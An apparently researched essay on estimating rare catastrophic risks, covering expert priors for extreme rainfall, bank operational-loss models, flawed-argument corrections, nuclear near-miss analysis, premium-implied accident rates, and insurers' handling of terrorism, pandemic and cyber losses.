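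Reed estimated three quantities: the 10-year rainfall, the amount by which the 100-year rainfall exceeds it, and the further increase to the 1,000-year rainfall. For each he gave a median and a value it had a 10% chance of exceeding. These were 59 and 72 millimetres for the 10-year rainfall, 43 and 70 for the first increase, and 100 and 120 for the second. Coles and Tawn fitted a gamma distribution to each pair. Together, the three distributions determine a prior for the location, scale and tail-shape parameters of a standard model of extremes. Coles and Tawn then updated this prior with data from the days when rainfall exceeded 40 millimetres.

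With Reed's prior, the 95% interval for the 100-year rainfall was about half as wide as the interval from the gauge data alone. A rerun of the analysis on a nearly identical record shows where the data made a difference:

| Daily rainfall | Reed's median | Median after the data | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year level | 59 mm | 69 mm | 9 mm | 3 mm |
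| Increase to the 100-year level | 43 mm | 50 mm | 19 mm | 5 mm |
| Increase to the 1,000-year level | 100 mm | 96 mm | 15 mm | 14 mm |

More than fifty years of measurements greatly reduced the uncertainty about the 10-year level and the step to the 100-year level. They barely changed the estimate of the last step, which still depends almost entirely on Reed's judgement. If his range for that step was too narrow, the final estimate's range will also be too narrow.

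Coles and Tawn also had three estimates from Reed that they hadn't used in the prior. His estimates of the 30-year and 300-year rainfall agreed well with the prior. For the 3,000-year rainfall, he had given a median of 260 millimetres, but the prior implied about 351. Reed distrusted the model's extrapolation that far, and he has since said that he wouldn't trust an analysis of a single site beyond about twice the length of its record. The experts' numbers and the form of the model are separate judgements, and Reed disagreed with the model built from his own answers.

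### Three sources for bank losses

Banks face a similar problem with operational losses, which come from fraud, failed systems and mistakes. Basel II, a set of international rules on bank capital, required banks that used their own models for these losses to draw on their own records, data from other banks and expert judgement. A bank's own records typically contain few or no rare, large losses, according to *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009). Experts supply the missing estimates in workshops, where managers discuss the bank's weaknesses and judge how likely and how costly various losses are.

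*The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2006) uses Bayesian updating to combine a bank's losses with one other source. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) combines the bank's losses with both industry data and expert opinion. Industry data supply the prior, which describes how the loss rate varies between banks, and the bank's own losses update it as before. The new step is to treat each expert's opinion as one more observation, a noisy measurement of the bank's true rate that is right on average. The more noise the analyst assumes, the less weight the opinion gets, and with unlimited noise the estimate reduces to the ordinary credibility formula.

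In their example, industry data suggest 0.5 losses a year, with a two-thirds chance that a bank's rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75. That prior is worth about seven years of data. An expert at the bank says 0.7, and the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 50% for this opinion. Lambrigger and colleagues then drew fifteen years of losses at random using a true rate of 0.6. The first four years happened to contain no losses, and all fifteen contained ten. They also tried an expert who says 0.4. Their formulas give these estimates of the yearly rate:

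| Years of data | Bank's losses only | Losses and industry data | All three, expert says 0.7 | All three, expert says 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The expert helps most at the start, when the bank's own record gives a misleading estimate of zero. Even the expert who says 0.4 improves the four-year estimate. By year fifteen, the estimate without any expert is the closest to the truth. However, these results come from one simulated record, and the true rate lies between the industry average and the first expert's opinion, which favours estimates that combine the two.

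Lambrigger and colleagues combine industry data, an expert's opinion and a bank's own losses to estimate the tail index of a power law for loss size. In their example, the industry prior has a mean of 4.5, the expert's estimate is 3.5 and the true index is 4. The estimate from the bank's losses alone is 7.3 after three losses and falls to 2.7 after five, because the fifth loss is unusually large. The estimate from all three sources falls only from 4.8 to 3.4. After fifteen losses, the two methods give 3.8 and 3.9.

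These tails are much lighter than those of cyber losses, and the method has a problem with heavier tails. The gamma prior gives some probability to a tail index below 1, where the expected loss is infinite. However small that probability, it makes the overall expected loss infinite too. The paper avoids this by allowing only values above 1. That may be reasonable for a bank, but for cyber losses it would assume that the expected loss is finite, which is in dispute.

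The expert's assumed standard deviation of 50% is a judgement too, and Lambrigger and colleagues suggest that a regulator could supply it. When a bank has several experts, they propose estimating it from the spread of their answers. This can give the experts far too much weight. The four scientists on the first hurricane panel gave rates for severe landfalls that differed by less than 5%. If the standard deviation were set at 5% and the four opinions were treated as independent, the formula would give them as much weight as about 1,800 years of hurricane records, although all four scientists had relied on the same few decades. Lambrigger and colleagues acknowledge that real experts' errors are correlated, so adding more experts can't remove the uncertainty.

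### When the model itself may be wrong

So far the insurer has been unsure about the numbers in its model, but has taken the model for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

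A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the total probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be far more likely that the argument was flawed than that it was sound.

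Making the calculated risk smaller hardly lowers the total risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made at the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. With the same assumptions about flaws, the total would still be one in a million.

The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. If a catastrophe model puts the chance of a billion-dollar year at 0.4%, adding one in a million makes almost no difference. But suppose the same model gives a $10 billion year a chance of one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the model's tail is wrong, and the true chance in that case is one in a thousand, the overall chance is about 51 in a million, or about fifty times the model's figure.

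An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step has a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far above the calculated risk. The analysis did contain survivorship bias, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival, and nobody corrected this until the collider had been running for five years.

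One objection is that the added term is a guess. Nobody has measured the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, so the correction may replace a careful calculation with two invented numbers.

But leaving the term out is also a guess, since it sets the term to zero. That would be right only if the argument couldn't be flawed, or if the catastrophe couldn't happen even with a flaw. In the example, the total stays below two in a billion only if the added term is below one in a billion. With a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below one in a million. Someone who wants to take the report at face value needs a reason to believe the chance is that low.

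Retraction rates also give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physics may be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never retracted. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more generally that people cannot avoid using rough probabilities from experts when they have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options.

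The objection is still partly right. There is very little evidence about the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, so the corrected figure of one in a million is no more reliable than the guesses behind it. A flaw in a safety argument also doesn't mean the danger is real. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom repaired the collider analysis, their new bound of less than one in a trillion per year was lower than the old one. A sensible starting point for estimating the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is whatever one would have believed without the calculation.

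Ord and colleagues apply their argument to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported one in a billion is right, the remaining 10% chance of one in a million brings the average to about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. The best way to lower this estimate is to find a separate argument for safety. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the risk added by possible flaws shrinks to one in a billion. Two catastrophe models that use the same panel's hurricane rates would not be independent.

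An insurer can build the same correction into its prior. Suppose it gives 95% weight to the confident panel's prior and 5% to the possibility that the panel overlooked something and the true rate is 0.04, or once in 25 years. Its estimated rate starts at 0.0058 and falls to 0.0045 after thirty years without an event. If one event occurs in those thirty years, the chance that the panel was wrong rises from 5% to about 16%, and the estimated rate rises to 0.0103, compared with 0.0049 for an insurer that trusted the panel completely. The expected yearly loss is then $13.3 million instead of $7.9 million.

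The 5% is also a guess, and the result depends on it. With 0.5%, the expected loss after one event would be only $8.5 million. The insurer should therefore calculate its premium and capital for several values, and choose those values before the disaster, when it is easier to be honest about how far it trusts the panel.

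## Near misses as evidence when accidents are very rare: nuclear power

Ord and colleagues argue that a calculated risk is only as good as the reasoning behind it. This was already true of nuclear power in 1975, when the American government had a detailed calculation of how often a reactor core would melt, but no such accident at a power reactor of the standard American type to check it against. The first one happened in 1979. To get more evidence, the regulator turned to near misses, events that could have become catastrophes if something else had gone wrong. Nuclear regulators call them precursors.

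A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel in the core overheats and can melt. Engineers call this core damage and state its frequency per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.

### The Reactor Safety Study

A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen produced the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, under the sponsorship of the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it in 1975. The team had no core melts to count, so it added up the probabilities of the many chains of failures that could cause one. Nobody had done this for a reactor before. Stephen Hanauer, an official, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

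The method uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as the loss of electricity from outside the plant, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree traces the failure of one system back to failures of its parts.

Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every ten years. It then relies on two diesel generators, either of which is enough, and on a steam-driven pump if both fail. Each generator fails to start 5% of the time, so separate faults stop both 0.25% of the time. The generators also share a fuel supply, and bad fuel stops both another 1.75% of the time, for a total of 2%. If the pump fails 5% of the time, power losses lead to core damage 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 times per reactor-year, or once in 10,000 reactor-years. An analyst who overlooked the shared fuel supply would estimate once in 80,000.

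Rasmussen's team worked through such chains for two real plants and used judgement where it had too few records of failures. It estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, with a 90% range from one per 100,000 to one per 4,000.

In 1978 a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study. According to a summary by the NRC, the panel couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but thought the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also found the reasoning hard to trace and the replies to critics weak. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the panel had nevertheless commended the method. The NRC then said it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable, in a statement quoted by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

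Defenders of nuclear power agreed with part of this. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the consultancy Science Applications, argued that the study's average figures were most likely 12 times too high, but it also found the error ranges 13 times too small.

On 28 March 1979, a loss of cooling water and a valve that stuck open led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The study had named small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. An NRC history credits the accident with reviving interest in the method.

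The study's frequency estimate fared less well. American light-water reactors, the standard type, had run for 517 reactor-years by early 1981. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was only 2.6%, and even at the top of the study's range it was 12%.

### Scoring a near miss

Lewis's panel had recommended making more use of operating records, and the precursor method does this. For each near miss, analysts estimate the conditional probability of core damage given what had already gone wrong. They add up these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years.

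If the invented reactor loses outside power and both generators fail, only the pump can prevent core damage, so the event scores 0.05. Analysts also score equipment that was broken but not needed. Suppose inspectors find that both generators have been out of order for a tenth of a year. The chance of losing outside power in that time was about 0.01, so the score is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. A real case of this kind occurred in January 1993, when an operator at Three Mile Island Unit 1, next to the destroyed reactor, set valves so that water bypassed both coolers used to remove heat after a shutdown. According to the NRC record, the coolers were unavailable for about three hours.

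Now suppose a fleet of such reactors runs for 1,000 reactor-years and has two power losses in which both generators fail, but the pump works each time. The scores add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct answer of one in 10,000. Counting only accidents would have given zero. At the true rates, the fleet has a 90% chance of running for 1,000 reactor-years without core damage but only a 14% chance of doing so without a double generator failure, so near misses provide evidence about the risk much earlier.

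They do so by replacing only part of the calculation with observations. The fleet's record shows how often the generators fail when needed, but the 0.05 for the pump still comes from a fault tree or from tests. If the pump would really fail half the time in such an emergency, for example because its controls run on batteries that soon go flat, every score is ten times too low. Two successes would be weak evidence against this, since a pump that fails half the time would still work twice in a row a quarter of the time.

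The method can also count the same danger more than once. Suppose the fleet runs for 10,000 reactor-years, has 1,000 power losses, and everything happens exactly as often as expected. An analyst who scores every power loss gets:

| After the power loss | Events | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generators worked | 980 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| The generators failed, the pump worked | 19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
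| Both failed, and the core was damaged | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The total is 2.93, which gives a frequency of one in 3,400, nearly three times the true value. Each row alone would give roughly the right answer, because each estimates the same risk from a different stage of the accident. An analyst can avoid the error by using only one stage, or reduce it by leaving out the mildest events. In practice, near misses vary too much to be sorted into stages this neatly.

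### What the American near misses showed

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, applied the method to American reactors for the NRC. They screened about 19,400 reports that plant operators had filed on events from 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 in detail and classed 169 as precursors. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 instances of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times the frequency in the Reactor Safety Study.

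Three events dominated the total. One was Three Mile Island, which counted as an actual case of core damage and made up about half the estimate. The others were a 1975 fire that burned through control cables at Browns Ferry in Alabama, and the loss of many instruments at Rancho Seco in California in 1978. Adding the accident to the near misses may have counted the same risk twice, as in the table, but even half the estimate would be at least 17 times the 1975 figure.

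Minarick and Kukielka also found that the frequencies of disturbances and the failure rates of safety functions often agreed with the Reactor Safety Study within a factor of ten. But errors within that range multiply along a chain of failures. If three numbers in a chain are each four times too low, their product is 64 times too low.

The preface to their report warns that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or a hundred. Reducing it by a factor of a hundred would give about the 1975 figure. The NRC (1982) told its licensing boards that some of the conclusions might change after further review.

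INPO, an institute run by the nuclear industry, argued that the estimate was thirty times too high. A letter published by the NRC (1983) explains part of the difference. INPO added reactor-years up to 1982 but left out the precursors from the added years, which lowers the result however many precursors there were. It also gave credit for repairs and new procedures introduced after past events. Some credit is reasonable, since a plant with better equipment is safer. But operators usually fix the cause of a near miss, so an analyst who discounts every event whose cause has been fixed will discount most of them and conclude that the danger has passed.

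In 1991 the chairman of the NRC asked how the chance of a core melt had changed since the 1970s. In response, Taylor (1992), in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, summed the conditional probabilities for each year from 1969 to 1990, except 1982 and 1983, and divided each sum by that year's reactor-years. The sum for 1979 was 1.05, nearly all of it from Three Mile Island. The Browns Ferry fire accounted for 93% of the 1975 sum, and the Rancho Seco event accounted for 86% of the 1978 sum.

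So near misses have a heavy tail of their own, and a year's score depends mostly on whether it contains one very serious event. No event in the 1980s was nearly as serious as those three, though minor precursors continued at a fairly steady rate. At a rate of three per 517 reactor-years, we would expect about four such events in the 700 or more reactor-years that the study covered in the 1980s. The chance of none would be about 2%, so the risk from this kind of event probably fell.

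Taylor attributes much of the decline to changes after Three Mile Island. For example, improvements to the backup system that feeds water to the steam generators made it five to 100 times as reliable. A near miss from 1975 is therefore weaker evidence of a plant's risk in 1990 than of its risk in 1975.

Taylor is more cautious about the level of risk than about the trend, and says the absolute figure has "large uncertainties". Many plants had no risk study of their own, so the analysts used generic event trees and failure rates. They left out earthquakes, floods, high winds and, until shortly before the report, accidents during shutdown. The NRC was still trying to work out whether it could use precursors to estimate the actual risk across the industry.

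Better plant studies don't remove the problem if they leave out the same risks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a critique by an advocacy group, argues that such studies assume plants have no design faults, suffer no damage from ageing and have reactor vessels that cannot fail. Analysts who score near misses with these models build the same assumptions into every score.

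### Reading a frequency from insurance premiums

Insurers' premiums implied another estimate of the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers judged nuclear risk better than the government did, and he uses nuclear power as one precedent for requiring developers of advanced AI to carry insurance. He cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums a frequency of about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years, fifty times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study, and says that the NRC's 1992 report proved the insurers' numbers more accurate. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although he says that it didn't fund the research.

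The 1981 study is Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. They wanted to price a new kind of insurance, which would pay to dismantle a reactor after an accident, and looked at existing premiums for guidance. Their formula can be written as

P = R × (1 − N) × F / (S × A)

P is the yearly probability of a very large claim, S is what the insurer pays for one, and F is the share of all losses that comes from such claims. R is the premium for one reactor, and N is the share of the premium that goes to expenses. A adjusts for everything else, such as interest, refunds and any charge for bearing risk.

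Commercial property insurance cost between $1.0 million and $1.75 million per reactor in 1981 and paid at most $300 million. Chernick and colleagues put expenses at 30% and F at 75%. With A at 1, the lower premium gives $1.0 million × 0.7 × 0.75, or $525,000, which is 1/571 of $300 million. The higher premium gives 1/327. They made similar calculations for liability insurance, which pays for harm to people outside the plant. After adjusting for A, they settled on about one in 400, with extremes of one in 750 and one in 200. Two insurance pools owned by the utilities gave estimates from one in 64 to one in 2,173, depending on whether the pools planned to refund premiums or demand more after an accident.

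These figures are for large insurance claims, which can arise without core damage. Chernick and colleagues say the 1975 Reactor Safety Study itself assumed that accidents causing major damage to a plant were much more common than core melts, so some of the fiftyfold gap may come from comparing different events. They give three other possible explanations: bias in the study, different sources of information and a mistake in their own formula.

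The charge for uncertainty could explain more of the gap. Chernick and colleagues subtracted expenses from the premiums but assumed that insurers charged nothing extra for risk, partly because a nuclear accident would be small compared with the whole industry's profits. In the Monroe County hurricane premium, the extra charge was twice the expected loss. If nuclear insurers had charged at the same rate, their premiums would imply about one accident in 1,200 reactor-years. The true charge was probably lower, and the 30% subtracted for expenses may already have included some of it, since the commercial property pool's actual expenses had averaged only 16.5%.

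Timing matters most for Trout's claim, because he presents the premiums as evidence that the insurers were accurate in advance. But the premiums date from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then anyone could divide one accident by 517 reactor-years and get a figure close to one in 400. The 75% in the formula also comes largely from that accident.

An older estimate supports Trout's argument better. Chernick and colleagues cite a 1973 calculation by Herbert Denenberg, made before the accident, which used liability premiums to estimate a rate of one accident per 1,700 reactor-years. That is about twelve times the rate the Reactor Safety Study later published, one in 20,000, and it makes one accident in 517 reactor-years about nine times as likely. However, Denenberg used the price of the last million dollars of cover, and Chernick and colleagues doubted that this price meant much,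 because plant owners had to buy all the liability cover on offer.

The 1992 report doesn't prove the insurers were right. It never mentions them, and its highest yearly score comes from an accident they already knew about when they set the 1981 premiums. It also describes risk falling in the following decade.

A simple count of accidents gives a similar answer. The record up to early 1981 is about 14 times as likely at a rate of one in 400 as at one in 20,000. But by 1992 American reactors had run for roughly another 1,000 reactor-years without core damage, which is about 12 times as likely at the lower rate. The whole record is therefore almost equally likely at either rate, and more likely at a rate between them, such as one in 1,500. The evidence supports the view that the risk in the 1970s was higher than the government's study estimated, as premiums implied. It doesn't show that one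 in 400 was right, especially for the years after 1981.

### Inspecting each site

Nuclear liability insurers had very few claims to learn from. By 1981 they had paid about $28 million for Three Mile Island and set aside another $50 million, while all other reactor incidents together had cost them less than $350,000. Insurers ordinarily compare claims across customers to find out which customers are riskier, but nuclear insurers could learn little this way because one accident accounted for almost all their losses.

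American Nuclear Insurers, the association through which insurers pool this cover, sends engineers to inspect each site instead. It developed alongside the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required plants to carry insurance and which Trout treats as a precedent for AI. The association uses the inspections to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the site's basic premium. Trout reports that the factor correlates with the NRC's assessments of plants and with a safety index from INPO.

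This agreement is some evidence that the inspectors notice real differences in how well companies run their plants, particularly as INPO usually keeps its index private. But all three measures could reflect good management and tidy maintenance rather than the chance of a core melt. The inspectors can also read the NRC's reports, so their ratings may not be independent of them. A better test would be whether sites with poor ratings later had more precursors, or more serious ones.

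The size of a premium is a poor guide to safety even if the ratings are good. According to Chernick and colleagues, liability premiums varied mainly with a plant's location and size. Premiums were higher for plants near cities because an accident there would harm more people, whether or not one was more likely.

Trout also points out that nuclear insurance has been profitable and that insurers have kept more of the risk instead of passing it on to reinsurers. Profits are weak evidence that premiums are high enough, because accidents are so rare. At one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, a pool covering 100 reactors would expect one accident in a century, so it could charge far too little for decades and still make money every year. Policy limits would also cap its loss if an accident happened.

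### The accident record since Three Mile Island

American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981 without any more core damage. If the rate had stayed at one in 400 reactor-years, the chance of this would be less than one in 20,000. Either the rate was already lower than that in 1981, or plants became much safer afterwards. The chance would be about 80% at the Reactor Safety Study's rate, but this doesn't confirm the study's estimate, which was for the plants of the 1970s.

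The rest of the world had two more major accidents. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, during a test for which the operators had disabled safety systems. Reactors of that design could become unstable at low power, so the accident was a poor guide to the frequency of core damage in American reactors. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The diesel generators started, but a tsunami then flooded most of them along with the electrical equipment, and three cores melted.

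Statistical estimates from this record depend on what the analyst counts. Before Fukushima, reactors worldwide had run for about 14,500 reactor-years with two major accidents, or one per 7,250 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises the rate to one in 4,800. Counting its three melted cores separately raises it to one in 2,900, although a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Including early accidents at unusual reactors also changes the estimate. Chernick and colleagues added six such American reactors to their data, which contributed only 22 reactor-years but included a second accident, at Fermi 1 in Michigan. The rate rose from one in 517 to one in 270.

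By the mid-2020s, reactors worldwide had accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents over that period give a rate of about one per 6,700 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from one in 32,000 to one in 2,300. The interval includes the Reactor Safety Study's figure and excludes the one inferred from premiums, but the estimate averages over very different designs, regulators and decades.

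Near misses could have warned of the danger at Fukushima. In December 1999 a storm flooded parts of the Blayais plant in France and disabled pumps in its safety systems. Multiplying the ordinary probability of losing outside power by the ordinary probability of generator failure would have made the combination look very rare, because the calculation treats the two failures as independent. An earthquake and the tsunami that follows it can cause both within an hour. The American precursor scores up to 1990 left out earthquakes and floods, so they couldn't have shown how often one natural disaster would cause both failures.

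## Risks that were missing from the model: terrorism, pandemics and cyber attacks

Insurers have also left disasters out of their models, just as analysts who studied American near misses left out floods. Before 2001 insurers had not allowed for a terrorist attack that could destroy several skyscrapers, and before 2020 many had not allowed for governments closing every restaurant in a country at once.

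### Uncertain and unlisted risks

The billion-dollar event in the three-event example is an uncertain risk because the model includes it but the insurer doesn't know whether its yearly rate is 0.004 or 0.008. An unlisted risk has no rate in the model because nobody thought to include it. Trout calls the two kinds known unknowns and unknown unknowns. After reviewing how insurers priced cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, he concludes that they do well with risks they have recognised and fail "ruinously" with the rest.

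The usual corrections don't work on a risk that is missing from the model. Bayesian updating can't raise a probability that starts at zero. Even experts with perfect scores on seed questions can answer only the target questions that the analyst thinks to ask. Claims arrive only after the event happens, and someone then has to add the risk to the model by hand.

An analyst can add a line for "everything else", but people tend to make it too small. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram gave "all other problems" about 8%. When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

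An insurer can use its past claims to roughly estimate the chance that its next large loss will have a completely new cause. If it has had 40 large losses, and ten of them had causes that appear only once in its records, that chance is about 10/40, or 25%. This estimate comes from a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking. It assumes that the mix of causes stays the same, and it doesn't show how much a loss from the new cause would cost.

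### Terrorism before and after 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in their commercial policies at no extra charge. They had reacted little to earlier attacks, in the US and elsewhere, that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion out of total damage of about $80 billion, which made them the most expensive event in insurance history up to then.

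Insurers knew that terrorists bombed buildings but had not accounted for an attack this large, so Trout's claim that they entirely failed to foresee this risk is too strong. This case is closer to a hurricane catalog that stops at Category 3 than to one with no hurricanes.

Insurers and reinsurers had lost much of their capital, and they quickly excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. It's hard to justify such a jump as a revised estimate of the rate. In the gamma-Poisson model, one event in a short record multiplies the estimated rate by about (a + 1)/a, where a is the number of imaginary events in the prior. A 275-fold increase would require a prior worth less than 1/270 of an event. Some of the increase must have come from the shortage of capital and from fear of another attack.

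Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which created a backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear. With that support, insurers resumed selling terrorism cover, which they now had to price.

### How modellers put a rate on terrorism

Modelling companies released terrorism models within about a year of the attacks. These models have the same parts as a hurricane model. The catalog combines targets, such as airports and office towers, with weapons, such as truck bombs and hijacked planes. Engineers understand much about how blasts damage buildings, so a modeller can estimate the cost of a given bomb at a given address fairly well.

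The rates had to come mostly from experts. AIR, the company that sold one of the early hurricane models, questioned former intelligence and security officials in a Delphi study. RMS combined expert judgement with game theory, which analyses how opponents respond to each other's choices.

Suppose a panel expects one serious plot every two years and estimates that 10% of plots will succeed, that 20% of successful attacks will hit a particular city, and that 5% of those will use a large truck bomb. The rate of successful large truck bomb attacks in that city is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0005 a year, or one every 2,000 years. Errors in the four numbers multiply, as they do in a chain of reactor failures.

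Unlike hurricanes, terrorists react to defences. Suppose attackers would choose tower A 80% of the time and tower B 20% of the time. If guards make tower A impossible to attack, the total risk falls by 80% in a model with fixed probabilities. But if the attackers switch to tower B, the total risk stays the same. A committee of the US National Academies raised this objection in 2008 when it reviewed the government's assessment of biological attacks. It recommended treating terrorists as intelligent opponents rather than giving their choices fixed probabilities.

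Underwriters, the insurance staff who decide which risks to accept and at what price, seem to share these doubts. Trout reports, from anecdotal evidence, that they find the models very uncertain but better than nothing. They still use them, and the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) says that prices for terrorism cover in workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work, are based at least partly on these models.

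Later losses provide little evidence about whether the rates are right. The same report estimates that insurers earned as much as $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, or about $2.8 billion a year, not counting companies that insure themselves. Before expenses and inflation, that would pay for another loss of $32.5 billion every 12 years or so. No such loss occurred in those 23 years. But even if attacks of that size happened once every 12 years on average, there would be about a 15% chance of 23 years without one, so their absence is weak evidence that terrorism cover is overpriced.

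### The pandemic in two kinds of policy

Before COVID-19, life insurers had listed pandemics as a risk, but many other insurers had not. An epidemic can kill many life insurance policyholders in the same year, so life insurers plan for one using data from past epidemics and models of how diseases spread. European rules also require them to hold capital against this risk. Trout finds that life insurers came through the pandemic fairly well.

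COVID-19 also cost life insurers less than it might have because it mostly killed older people, who tend to have less life insurance than parents of young children. A pandemic like the one in 1918, which killed many young adults, would have been a harder test of their models.

Business-interruption insurance pays a company for lost income when it can't operate, usually because of damage such as a fire. Insurers selling it had not foreseen long lockdowns and the supply problems that followed. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but some lost in court because the wording was unclear.

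Insurers couldn't have learned about these risks from years of ordinary claims. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 restaurants, each with a 1% chance a year of a fire that closes it and costs $50,000. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, or $5 million, and if the fires are independent, the total will rarely be more than 30% above that. A lockdown that closes every restaurant costs $500 million, as much as a century of ordinary claims. Even with a perfect estimate of the fire rate, the insurer's estimate of its worst year would be far too low.

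These insurers clearly knew about pandemics, because they tried to exclude them. But they missed how a virus could lead to a government order, and the order to a claim under a policy written with fires in mind. One department of an insurance company can therefore list a risk that another omits. An insurer can look for such gaps by taking each disaster that any department models and asking every other department which of its policies might have to pay.

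This also weakens Trout's rule that insurers price recognised risks well. Terrorism and pandemics were both recognised risks in some sense, but he classes them as unknown for the insurers that lost money. If an analyst decides after a disaster whether insurers had recognised the risk, almost any failure can count as an unknown unknown. Trout has a stronger argument when he says that governments and other businesses didn't foresee the lockdowns either.

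### Cyber claims go out of date

Unlike terrorism, cyber attacks produce plenty of claims, but criminals keep changing their methods, so old claims soon become a poor guide.

Insurers judge their prices with the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums earned over the same period. According to Trout, they usually aim for 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% suggests they charged too much.

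In 2017, two worldwide cyber attacks cost insurers about $60 million (WannaCry) and $3 billion (NotPetya). The loss ratio of American cyber insurers that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years. Trout takes this as evidence that the insurers had successfully priced in such attacks.

American cyber policies can't have covered most of the NotPetya loss. In 2024, when the market was much larger than in 2017, American cyber premiums were $4.79 billion, according to the Federal Insurance Office. Even on that amount, a loss ratio of 32.4% would mean only about $1.6 billion for all cyber claims, roughly half of what NotPetya cost. Some of the loss fell on insurers in other countries, and much of it on property insurers. Merck, a drug company, claimed $1.4 billion under property policies that didn't clearly exclude cyber attacks. For those insurers, NotPetya was another unlisted risk, and the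 loss ratio for cyber insurance doesn't include their losses.

Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 as ransomware attacks surged, and insurers quickly raised their premiums. Trout blames the pandemic, because staff moved to home computers that their employers had not secured, and criminals exploited people's fear and their reliance on official advice. He therefore counts the excess losses as a failure to price pandemics rather than cyber attacks.

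The pandemic probably contributed to the increase in cyber claims, but insurers had to pay them whatever the cause. Eling and colleagues found that malicious incidents had been growing roughly exponentially for two decades, so some increase was likely even without the pandemic. Cyber insurance is meant to cover changes in how criminals attack, and almost any pricing will look good in a test that leaves out the worst years because something unexpected happened in them.

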